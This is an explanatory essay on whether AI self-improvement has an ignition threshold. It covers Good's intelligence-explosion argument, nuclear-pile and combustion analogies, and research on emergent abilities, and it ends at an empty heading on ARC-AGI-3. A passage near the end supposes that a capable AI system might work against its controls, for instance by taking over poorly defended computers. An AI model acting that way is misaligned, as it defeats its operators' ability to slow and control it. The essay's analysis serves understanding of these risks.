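# From sparks of general ability to a self-sustaining intelligence explosion: whether there is a sharp threshold and how to recognise it

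## What the question asks: sparks, general ability and an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems help to produce better AI systems, which in turn help more, so capability escalates rapidly. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965. People writing about AI often use the language of fire and chain reactions to describe how it might begin. Before Good, Alan Turing had compared a mind to an atomic pile near its critical size, and in 2023 a group at Microsoft reported "sparks" of general intelligence in a language model. The comparison suggests a point of ignition after which progress keeps itself going and no longer depends on people pushing it along. It is far from obvious that AI research has such a point, or that anyone could recognise it from measurements.

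### Some terms from machine learning

A model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers train it on a great deal of text and other data, using a procedure that makes small changes to the numbers to improve its predictions. OpenAI trained GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, to predict the next word of a text, and the model writes its answers by predicting one word after another.

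Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform to train a model. More compute generally produces a more capable model, and researchers keep finding methods that reach the same capability with less. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled, and the developer's existing chips can do the work of twice as many. Better methods can therefore substitute for more hardware, which is a large part of why AI that could find such methods would matter.

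An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It receives a goal, takes a step such as running some code, reads the result and takes another step. The agents described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* can also delegate hours of work to other agents.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) lists the usual ones for language models, including GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Once models score close to full marks, a benchmark can no longer distinguish between them, so one that ranked the models of 2023 may be useless for those of 2026. A capability index addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one score. Typically, a statistical procedure jointly estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model. Because some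 models have been tested on both old and new benchmarks, the index can compare models that have no benchmark in common.

### Where the "sparks" come from

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* is a 155-page paper that Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published in March 2023, after several months with an early version of GPT-4. A New York Times report, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, describes what they tried. They asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable pile, and GPT-4 proposed setting the eggs in three rows on the book and the laptop on top of them. They asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. They also asked for a drawing of a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing figures with code. When they deleted the lines that drew the horn, GPT-4 put a horn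 back. They also requested a letter in Gandhi's voice supporting an electron's candidacy for US president.

The tasks were deliberately odd because Bubeck wanted questions whose answers nobody could find online, and he was fairly sure that nobody had ever posted a unicorn drawn in TikZ. In Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), an interview from the same month, he explained why ordinary benchmarks were unsuitable. They were too easy for GPT-4, and its training data might have included the answers. GPT-4 could reproduce a code that Google had hidden in its BIG-bench test suite to detect this problem. Exams written for people were unsuitable because they are designed for candidates who remember previous days, while GPT-4 started every session with no memory of earlier ones.

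The paper concluded that GPT-4 "attains a form of general intelligence" (quoted in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), but Bubeck accepted his interviewer's description of this as only a "lowercase" version of artificial general intelligence (AGI). GPT-4 kept no memory between sessions, and users could not easily teach it new concepts. It could solve Olympiad-level problems but still make mistakes when adding two numbers. When Bubeck gave it a sum and asked which single digit to change so that the total would change in a certain way, it named a wrong digit without trying the alternatives, then justified its wrong answer. In early 2023, it also could not prove theorems that no human had proved. The paper's claim was not about AI that improves AI.

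Critics objected to the method. The psychologist and AI researcher Gary Marcus called the claim silly because it was open to any interpretation, and asked in *The Sparks of AGI?* whether a pocket calculator might also count as an early and incomplete AGI. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University noted, in the report that Khaleej Times reprinted, that the paper itself described its approach as subjective and informal. Outsiders could not repeat the experiments because the public version of GPT-4 differed from the one Microsoft had tested. Microsoft also had $13 billion invested in OpenAI. These are fair complaints about the word "general" but weaker ones about the individual feats. A single drawing of a unicorn shows that a model can draw one, but not how often it fails, and a claim of general ability depends on failure rates. Ece Kamar, another Microsoft researcher, said the behaviours were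 "not always consistent".

Given that gap, "spark" can usefully mean an impressive result by an AI system that does not yet show reliable ability across tasks. Bubeck and his colleague Peter Lee said they chose the word because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination; it was not based on a theory of ignition.

### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion is much older. Good opened his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by predicting that such a machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". His famous passage on the explosion is only a few lines long, and Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spelled out the unstated reasoning, which has the following steps.

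1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human being can.
4. If human beings designed the ultraintelligent machine, it can therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. That machine can do the same in its turn, and so can each of its successors.
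6. So there is an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Steps 3 and 4 follow almost by definition from the steps before them. The argument is most likely to fail between step 4 and step 6, in going from "can design better machines" to "explosion". An endless series of improvements need not add up to a large one. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series designs a better one, as Good said, but all the gains multiplied together raise intelligence only about 21% above its starting level. If each generation instead gained 10%, intelligence would double in a little over seven generations and pass a hundred times its starting level in forty-nine.

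The argument therefore depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail if returns diminish, as in the 10% example, if intelligence has a ceiling, or if more intelligent systems turn out not to be much better designers. But it only has to hold for one kind of system, and for enough generations to get far beyond the human level.

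Chalmers concedes that if the argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds on one scale of intelligence, someone can almost certainly construct another, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. An "explosion" in a capability index may therefore partly reflect how the index spaces its units, so a claim of explosion has to rest on a scale that people have independent reasons to care about.

The six steps also don't specify how long a generation takes. To conclude that superintelligence would follow soon, Chalmers has to add a separate premise, that the machines will run on much faster hardware than brains. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong, but this doesn't affect the argument, which concerns what would happen if such a machine existed. Good also wrote that people would need to invent nothing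 further after such a machine, so long as it was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it. Later quotations often omit this condition, but *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) includes it.

### Three transitions

Talk of sparks and explosions conflates three changes that aren't necessarily connected. The first is a sudden rise in a single ability. The second is a shift from impressive feats to reliable generality, meaning consistent success across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar and long ones. The third is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if outside inputs, such as human labour and compute, stay fixed. Ashley Llorens, who interviewed Bubeck for Microsoft Research, called GPT-4 and its successors "a phase change", but it is unclear which of the three he meant.

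AlphaGo Zero, which the company DeepMind built in 2017, is a real case of a sudden rise in ability without general ability or an intelligence explosion. It learned the board game Go without any record of human games. According to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, it played itself millions of times and within days could defeat the earlier versions of AlphaGo that had beaten the world's best players. It could only play Go, and people designed the systems that came after it.

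Reliable generality could arrive without a jump or a feedback loop. Suppose engineers learn over several decades to simulate a human brain, a little more faithfully each year, until they have a machine with the full range of human abilities. Chalmers points out that beyond a certain point better emulation does not give greater intelligence. He adds that many fast copies might still speed up the search for some other method, so a feedback loop could start later by another route. Humans show that general intelligence can exist without such a loop, since the method that produces them does not yield a more intelligent generation each time someone applies it with more skill.

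Self-sustaining acceleration does not require generality. Chalmers shows that the argument needs only some capacity that amplifies itself, and he suggests programming ability as a candidate. A system might write and test code for training models but do nothing else well, and each new version might be only slightly better than the last. If every improvement still made the next one come sooner, progress would accelerate steadily without a sudden jump. Whether other abilities also improved would depend on how closely they track programming ability, which Chalmers regards as an open question for each ability.

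"AGI" is a poor name for any of these because its meaning keeps changing. The essay *agi (disambiguation)* traces the term from the early 2000s, when one of its originators defined it by self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve unforeseen problems, to OpenAI's "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It concludes that no single day will separate the time before AGI from the time after. That may well be right about general ability, but it would not settle whether a feedback loop has a threshold.

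### Two meanings of "explosion"

Authors also disagree about how fast growth must be to count as an intelligence explosion. Some use the term for any rapid increase in capability, others only for growth that would reach infinity at a finite date. If machines took two years to design successors twice as fast as themselves, those successors would do the same work in one year, the next generation in six months, and so on. The total would be four years, for an infinite number of generations. Chalmers, who sets out this case, immediately adds that physics would prevent it.

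In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) distinguishes an intelligence explosion from growth to infinity, and doubts that anyone working on the subject expects a real quantity to become infinite. Certain equations predict such growth, but they stop describing the world before the quantity reaches infinity. From here on, "intelligence explosion" means rapidly escalating capability driven by AI improving AI, whether or not a formula for it reaches infinity. "Singular growth" means growth that would reach infinity at a finite date if the model held throughout.

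Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Ord uses it for any case in which AI contributes to the research that produces better AI, even if people still do almost all the work and even if the gains soon taper off. Ord's wider sense is more useful here because it leaves open whether the process becomes an intelligence explosion.

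### Why the question is live

In the wide sense, recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, and in 2026 the leading companies began to say publicly how far along they think they are. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Anthropic says its model Claude now leads about a quarter of its model research and development under human supervision. It wants AI companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin to build their own successors, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in June in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. In September, several heads of AI companies joined a call to slow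 down. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News in the same report that attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems had so far brought minor improvements and no great creative leaps. A plan to slow down when models start building their successors depends on people being able to tell when that has happened, and the companies that would have to act do not yet define the event in the same way.

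## The comparison with fire and with chain reactions

The comparison with ignition could supply a definition that does not depend on any company's vocabulary, provided that its parts have counterparts in AI research. The oldest version of the comparison concerns single minds. Turing (1950) was answering an objection, which he credited to the mathematician Ada Lovelace, that a machine can only do what people tell it to. On that view, a person can "inject" an idea into a machine, which responds and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing then offered a second comparison, with an atomic pile (an early name for a nuclear reactor). A neutron that enters a small pile from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance will very likely grow until it destroys the pile.

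Turing thought that most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few are supercritical and may turn one idea into a whole theory. Animals' minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical. He asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?" He gave no answer, and he described the passage as a recitation "tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument. His supercritical machine would have many ideas, but unlike Good's machine, it need not have ideas for building a better machine.

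In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took up Good's argument and asked how much further improvement an AI would get by putting its gains back into improving itself. He illustrated this with Chicago Pile-1, the stack of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in 1942. The key number for the pile was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to. If the corresponding number for AI is below one, each round of reinvestment adds less than the one before, and there is an "intelligence fizzle". If it is slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, and if it is far above one, there is an explosion. He says in a footnote that he intended no argument by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent, and only wanted to start from a simple process.

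Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely more heavily on the image in the online material for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* answers its own question with "Probably". They point out that adding a little uranium moves k smoothly from just below one to just above it, and the pile then behaves completely differently, even though no new kind of neutron is involved. They compare waiting until AI slightly exceeds people at everything to watching early hominids make fire and asking to be woken when they are halfway to the moon. *The Fire We're Trying to Build* compares AI to fire because fire spreads without further human action, unlike a knife or a warhead, which stays where people put it.

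The nuclear pile shows that smooth changes in the parts of a system can produce an abrupt change in the whole, so steady progress on benchmarks does not rule out a threshold. But the pile is not evidence that AI research has one. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that nobody knows where the thresholds are.

### What makes a fire keep burning

Burning releases heat, and heat makes burning faster, so whether a fire sustains itself depends on how quickly the heat escapes. The Dutch chemist Jacobus van 't Hoff proposed that the reaction already goes on slowly at lower temperatures, and that ignition happens when it releases heat as fast as the surroundings carry it away. Many chemists in the 1880s believed that the reaction began only at a fixed ignition temperature for each fuel. Van 't Hoff saw that this contradicted experiments showing that reaction speeds change continuously with temperature.

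Semenov (1942), in *Thermal Theory of Combustion and Explosion*, turned this into mathematics. Take a gas at temperature T in a vessel whose walls are at temperature T₀. The heat that it releases per second is roughly

q₁ = A · e^(−E/RT)

where A grows with the pressure and volume of the gas, E is the energy that molecules need in order to react, and R is a constant. The heat that it loses through the walls is

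q₂ = B · (T − T₀)

where B depends on the area of the walls and how easily heat reaches them. The loss rises in a straight line with temperature, while the release curves upwards.

At low pressure the heat-release curve crosses the heat-loss line, and the gas warms a little until it reaches the temperature where they cross, then stays there. Raising the pressure lifts the curve until it only touches the line. At that point release equals loss, and one more degree of warming would add as much to the release as to the loss. At any higher pressure the gas releases more heat than it loses at every temperature, so it keeps getting hotter and explodes.

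The heat-release curve and the heat-loss line cross a second time, at a higher temperature. A spark that heats the gas past this second crossing makes it explode even at low pressure, because release again exceeds loss. After a weaker spark, the gas cools back down. A spark fails to light wet wood for a similar reason. Much of its heat goes into warming and evaporating water, so the wood never gets hot enough to replace the heat it loses.

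The ignition temperature therefore depends on the pressure, the size of the vessel and the walls as well as on the fuel. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, similarly finds that the threshold in a mathematical model of AI research need not lie at any particular level of capability. A thermometer would also give little warning of an explosion. In one of Semenov's examples, with walls at 700 kelvin (about 430 °C), the gas can become only about 16 degrees hotter than the walls before it explodes.

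Semenov's Nobel lecture, *Some problems relating to chain reactions and to the theory of combustion* (1956), connects fire with the atomic pile. Some mixtures ignite even when all the heat escapes, because the reaction produces highly reactive fragments of molecules, and each fragment can produce several more. If the vessel walls and impurities remove fragments faster than the reaction makes them, the mixture doesn't ignite. Phosphorus vapour can stay in contact with oxygen for days without reacting. Enlarging the vessel slightly, or removing a thin wire that absorbs fragments, can then set off an explosion. Semenov noted that the decisive change is sometimes too small to measure. Physicists found the same kind of limit when they discovered nuclear chain reactions in the late 1930s, and in Semenov's account every branching chain reaction has one.

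### The parts of a fire in AI research

| In a fire | In AI research | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Spark | An early improvement from outside the loop, usually by people | Loosely. The "sparks" of 2023 were feats by a model, and most feats add nothing to research |
| Kindling | Research tasks that AI can already do and check cheaply, such as writing and testing code | Fairly well, if success on them helps with harder research |
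| Fuel | Improvements that nobody has found yet | Loosely. Using an idea does not destroy it |
| Oxygen | Computing power | Fairly well, though a fire draws in its own air and people have to build and buy chips |
| Heat | The capacity to do AI research | Loosely, because it has no agreed unit |
| Heat loss | Gains that never reach the next system, and the growing difficulty of finding more | Fairly well. Both work against the feedback |

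Burtsev's model explicitly includes one kind of heat loss, in which only a fraction of the potential gain from AI's proposals carries over to the next system. Nobody may have time to evaluate a useful change, or it may fail when engineers try to integrate it. A laboratory with excellent AI researchers but a long review queue might be the closest equivalent to wet wood.

Fire and the pile lead to different expectations about breakthroughs. A large spark can start a fire under conditions in which a small one fails. In a pile with k below one, extra neutrons from outside raise the reaction rate for a while but leave k unchanged, so no burst, however large, starts a self-sustaining reaction. If AI research resembles a fire, a single major discovery could be enough to make progress self-sustaining, but if it resembles a pile, the discovery has to change how improvements lead to further improvements.

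### How much one spark can do below the threshold

Suppose each event causes k further events on average. The first event causes k, those cause k², and so on, so the total is

S = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

Everything after the first term is k times the whole series. So S = 1 + kS, which gives S = 1/(1 − k) as long as k is below one.

| k | Events from one spark, including the spark |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
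| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

In the last row the expected total has no limit. Since k is an average, a single spark can still go out by chance when k is a little above one.

The same formula applies to a steady supply of sparks. An example in the US Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) has k = 0.6 and a source that adds 100 neutrons each generation. The number of neutrons per generation rises from 100 to 160, 196 and 218, and settles at 250, which is 100 times 1/(1 − 0.6). At k = 0.986, it would settle at more than 7,000.

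Large amplification therefore comes before the threshold. Suppose people make 100 improvements to AI in each generation, and each improvement leads, through better AI, to an average of 0.9 more. The pace settles at 1,000 improvements per generation. AI accounts for nine out of ten of them, and progress is ten times as fast as it would be without the feedback. The process is still below the threshold, because it would die away if people stopped working. Neither AI's share of the research nor the speed-up it provides can show on its own that AI research has become self-sustaining.

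The reaction between hydrogen and chlorine is a more extreme case. Light splits a chlorine molecule into two atoms, which start a long chain of reactions. Max Bodenstein discovered the enormous yield in 1913. But the chain doesn't branch. Each link produces one successor until something breaks the chain, so k is just below one, and the reaction needs light to keep starting new chains.

### Taking the match away

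The simplest test of a fire is to remove the match and see whether the wood keeps burning. In AI research, the match is the outside input of human work and additional computing power. The useful version of the test holds human effort and compute fixed rather than removing them entirely. Without chips or electricity every AI system would stop, just as any fire goes out without oxygen, so the result would reveal nothing about the feedback.

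AI research could fail this test even if progress continued, since a fixed group of human researchers with no AI would go on making discoveries for years. These researchers correspond to a steady source of neutrons, and the pace of progress corresponds to the number of neutrons in each generation. The test is whether that pace levels off or keeps climbing.

Fermi's team used this procedure on Chicago Pile-1. They pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out six inches at a time, which raised k a little. After each step the neutron level rose and then settled at a new steady value. At 3:25 p.m. on 2 December 1942, Fermi ordered another twelve inches and predicted, "The trace will climb and continue to climb. It will not level off." The level doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes. This multiplied the radioactivity by about 16,000, according to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, another part of the online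 material by Yudkowsky and Soares.

Nobody has held the inputs to AI research fixed in this way. Companies hire more people and buy more chips, which could speed up progress even if the feedback were weak. In the simplest form of Burtsev's model, extra compute or effort speeds up progress without changing whether improvements amplify themselves. Accelerating progress while the inputs are growing therefore doesn't show that the process is self-sustaining, just as a rising neutron count doesn't show that a pile is critical if someone keeps adding more neutrons from outside.

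Even with fixed inputs, an observer near the threshold would have to wait a long time to tell which side of it the process is on. With 100 human improvements per generation, as before, the pace after ten generations is 956 per generation if k = 0.99 and 1,046 if k = 1.01. The first will eventually level off at 10,000 while the second keeps growing, but after ten generations they differ by only 9%. If an improvement needs half a year to feed back into research, as Burtsev assumes in his scenarios, ten generations take five years. No company is likely to freeze its staff and hardware for that long, so researchers have to estimate the strength of the feedback from its parts.

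The test also misses one kind of feedback, in which better AI earns money that buys more chips. Fixing compute in the experiment cuts this loop, although the loop could sustain growth in the real economy. A negative result would therefore mean that research alone does not sustain its own acceleration, but research and investment together still might.

### Why Fermi could control the pile

Chicago Pile-1 was barely over the threshold, with k = 1.0006, but that alone does not explain why its reaction rate took two minutes to double. Most neutrons appear at the instant of fission and cause the next fission in well under a thousandth of a second. If every neutron did so, Yudkowsky calculates, the reaction rate in a pile with the same k would have doubled every tenth of a second, far too fast for anyone to push a rod back in by hand.

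The pile was slower because about 0.65% of the neutrons arrive late. They come from the fragments of split atoms, which decay with half-lives from 0.23 to 55.7 seconds, according to training material from the International Atomic Energy Agency. This small share can have a large effect because the delay is so long. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, take 0.00005 seconds and the late ones take about 12.5 seconds, the average is 0.08 seconds, more than a thousand times longer than for prompt neutrons alone.

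The prompt neutrons in Fermi's pile had a k of about 0.995, so the reaction would have died out without the delayed neutrons, and the delay in their release limited how fast it could grow. If Fermi had raised k by roughly another 0.65%, the prompt neutrons alone could have sustained the reaction, and the delay would no longer have held it back. In an IAEA example with k at 1.012 and no delayed neutrons, the power rises more than sevenfold in a hundredth of a second and almost 500 million-fold in a tenth of a second.

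AI research has slow steps too, such as building chip factories. Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains quickly without waiting for new factories, for example by rewriting its own software. A slow step limits the pace only while the feedback needs it to keep the multiplication factor above one. Once faster routes can do that alone, the pace no longer depends on the slow step. The time one improvement takes to produce the next can therefore change abruptly, even when every part of the process changes gradually.

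Control also depended on knowing the physics in advance. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* records that smaller experiments with the pile's materials gave multiplication factors of 1.07 and 1.04 for two of the arrangements. These figures left out the neutrons that escape from a pile of limited size. Fermi calculated that the pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers, and his team put in neutron-absorbing rods as they added the 57th. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well. They may be right, though predictions based on good physics have also been wrong. They mention the Castle Bravo bomb test, whose yield was three times the prediction because a form of lithium that its designers thought inert took part in the reaction.

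### Where the comparison fails

Fire uses up its fuel, but a training method still works after a million people have used it, so the gains from a period of feedback in AI research can remain after the feedback ends. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, with numbers he chose for illustration, AI research is above the threshold only briefly but reaches general AI in about 13 years instead of 24. An observer who expected burnout to look like a fire going out would miss that AI stayed better than it would otherwise have been.

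Finding ideas can also make the remaining ones harder to find. A burning log makes the one beside it easier to light, whereas a research team that has made the easy improvements is left with the difficult ones. An equivalent of k for AI research therefore has to account for both how much each improvement helps researchers make the next one and how much harder the next one is to make.

A more basic problem is that there is no standard way to measure AI progress. Neutrons are identical and a detector can count them, but one improvement to AI may matter as much as a thousand others. Burtsev measures progress by the falling cost of completing a fixed set of tasks, and says that this is a local measure of research capability, not a universal scale of intelligence. Chalmers's warning that an explosion on one scale may not appear on another also applies to the match test, which cannot give a definite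 result until someone specifies what must keep speeding up.

AI could be more explosive than uranium, or harder to control, in two other ways. Fermi's reaction had a constant doubling time because k stayed at about 1.0006 while it ran. Better AI might raise its own k or shorten the time between generations, and then each doubling would come sooner than the last. Yudkowsky's other difference is that uranium does not work against its control rods, while a capable AI system with a goal might look for ways around whatever was slowing it down, for instance by taking over poorly defended computers. Its operators could not then assume that a limit would keep working as it had in earlier tests.

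## Whether single abilities appear suddenly

A jump in one ability is easier to study than a chain reaction in a whole field, because researchers can give the same test to models of increasing size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gathers many such comparisons. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so researchers could not have predicted the ability by extending the curve for the smaller models.

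The paper's graphs plotted test scores against training compute, on a scale where each step along the compute axis means ten times as much. Each line joined models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 or Google's LaMDA. The tasks included three-digit addition, unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. In the main set of tests, each model saw a few worked examples in its prompt, without further training. Under the definition quoted in *Emergence* (2025), an ability counted as emergent if models showed "random performance until a certain scale" and then did far better. On arithmetic, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while LaMDA needed about 68 billion. The paper's appendix lists 137 emergent abilities, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities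 in Large Language Models* (2025).

The points on these graphs are far apart. The GPT-3 family, for example, has no model between 13 billion and 175 billion adjustable numbers, so we can't tell from the graphs whether an ability improved suddenly or steadily between those sizes.

### The scoring objection

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. If the correct sum is 7,412 and a model writes 7,413, whole-answer scoring gives it zero, the same as for a random word. A model can therefore get steadily better at individual digits for a long time before its score rises.

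"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested in three ways whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. First, it rescored GPT-3 models' answers to multiplication and addition problems by how many pieces of each answer would have to change to make it correct. The jump became a smooth improvement. Larger sets of test questions also showed that the small models did better than chance, but their correct answers were too rare to show up in a short test. Second, the paper examined BIG-bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks. At most 5 of its 39 preferred scoring rules produced an emergent ability, and two all-or-nothing rules accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Third, it produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough score.

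The objection is a strong argument against the graphs, but those who raised it accepted that some discontinuities could be real, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes.

### A task with a hundred steps

Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must go right, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of the others. The whole task then succeeds with probability

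P = p¹⁰⁰

| Chance that one step succeeds | Steps right out of 100, on average | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90 | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 95 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99.9 | 90% |

Between the second and third rows, the share of correct steps rises from 95% to 99%, while the share of tasks finished successfully grows about sixtyfold.

The formula also shows how sudden a jump this kind of scoring can produce. If q = 1 − p is the chance that a step fails, then P is close to e^(−100q) when q is small. Success on the whole task rises from 0.1% to 10% when q falls from 6.7% to 2.3%, a factor of about 3. But the rise from 10% to 90% requires q to fall from 2.3% to 0.1%, a factor of about 22. A task with 1,000 steps needs error rates ten times lower, yet these ratios hardly change. A longer chain of steps therefore delays the rise without making it steeper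 when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

This gives a rough test of the objection. If ten times the compute halves a model family's error rate per step, the rise from 10% to 90% should take more than a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. If it happens within a tenfold increase, either the error rate per step fell unusually fast or the assumptions are wrong. The assumptions are often wrong for AI agents, which can notice a failed step and try again.

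The jump still matters to someone who needs the whole task done. A proof with one false step fails, and a program that crashes on its last line may be worth no more than one that crashes on its first. For such a user, the useful ability appears between p = 0.95 and p = 0.999. Schaeffer and his colleagues explained much of why it appears then and gave forecasters something better to track, but they did not show that its consequences would be gradual.

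### Changes inside the network

If scoring were the whole explanation, nothing inside a network should change abruptly. In several cases something does.

The oddest case is grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022. They trained small networks on tables of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, and held back part of each table as a test. In one run, the network memorised the entries it was shown within about a thousand training steps, but took close to a million to get the hidden entries right. Accuracy on the hidden entries stayed low for most of that time and then rose steeply.

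In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a network of this kind that added numbers modulo 113 by turning each number into an angle and combining the angles. This mechanism grew gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, while the network still failed on sums held out of training. Accuracy on those sums jumped later, as training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the mechanism. Grokking may be a poor guide to large language models, which see most of their training text only a few times.

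Induction heads are an example closer to how language models normally learn. An attention head is part of a network that selects which earlier words to use in predicting the next one. If a text has mentioned "Ms Okafor" and the word "Ms" appears again, an induction head finds the earlier "Ms" and raises the probability of "Okafor". Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that these heads form during a short period early in training, when models also abruptly become better at using earlier text to predict later text. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, shows only a small bump and otherwise falls smoothly.

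*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) gives causal evidence linking sudden abilities in language models to attention patterns that the models learned abruptly. Altering a small set of attention heads brought out an ability before it would have appeared naturally. The scoring stayed the same, so it can't easily explain this result. The paper also supports an earlier hypothesis that total loss still looks smooth because a model learns many separate skills, each abruptly but at different times. If there are a thousand equally important skills, one sudden gain moves the average by a tenth of a percent.

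*Evidence of Phase Transitions* addressed the Stanford group's challenge by using measures without a pass mark, including average word length and vocabulary growth in text written by small models. Several of these changed abruptly at the same point in training. The result shows that real reorganisation can happen, but because the models were small, it doesn't show how often reorganisation explains an ability in a large model.

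Abilities can also be plotted against loss rather than size. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested saved copies of models from different points in their training on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. Accuracy stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value, then began to rise. The same turning point appeared in the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, and in the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in its probabilities. A model that gives each of four options a 25% chance has a Brier score of 0.75, and even a slight preference for the correct option lowers it. This smooth score should therefore have revealed any slow early progress, but none appeared.

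In that experiment the loss fell smoothly, but the relation between loss and ability had a bend, with scores staying flat up to a threshold and then starting to climb. This is a weaker effect than a jump, where scores would leap to their final level at the threshold. It still counts against the idea that better scoring always removes the flat stretch.

### Whether anyone can see it coming

If a sudden ability rests on a mechanism that develops gradually, tracking that mechanism could help forecasters predict the ability, provided they knew what to look for. Nanda's group could follow the hidden progress of their network only because they had already worked out how it did addition. For a dangerous ability that no model yet has, there is no finished mechanism to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that testing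 a half-trained model gives limited assurance about the finished one.

Chance also makes abilities harder to forecast. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly* describes abilities whose arrival varies between training runs, although larger models learn the underlying patterns sooner on average. A forecaster could then estimate the probability that a model of a given size will have an ability, but could still be wrong about the next model.

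One method gives some warning before an ability appears. Charlie Snell and colleagues, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), gave small models extra training on a task that they could not yet do. With this training, the ability began to appear in smaller models than it otherwise would, and the size of this shift let the researchers estimate how large ordinary models would have to be to show it. In some cases they could forecast an ability in models with up to four times the compute of any they had used. That is useful notice for a company planning its next model, but it is little help in predicting what the one after that will do. The method also works only for abilities that someone has already named and built a test for.

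Reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily for mathematics, programming and agents, raises a further difficulty. A model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Suppose the model attempts each hundred-step problem 16 times and is rewarded only for finishing. At p = 0.95, only about 9% of problems produce even one success to learn from, but at p = 0.99, nearly all do. A small increase in the success rate per step therefore gives the model many more successes to learn from, which raises that rate further.

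In reinforcement learning, the model also learns from its score, so an all-or-nothing reward can produce a real acceleration in the underlying skill. The scoring objection misses this because it assumes that a score only measures a model. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Yiyou Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported this pattern on some families of programming problems that the model had failed in every attempt. The reward stayed near zero for a long stretch of training, then climbed abruptly to almost perfect. Giving partial credit at the start was one of the things that made this learning possible.

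Forecasters may be able to predict where such gains will come better than when. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), today's reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and its answers can be checked exactly. That would favour programming over, say, diplomacy. It would also include much of AI research, where a computer can check whether a program runs faster.

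### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

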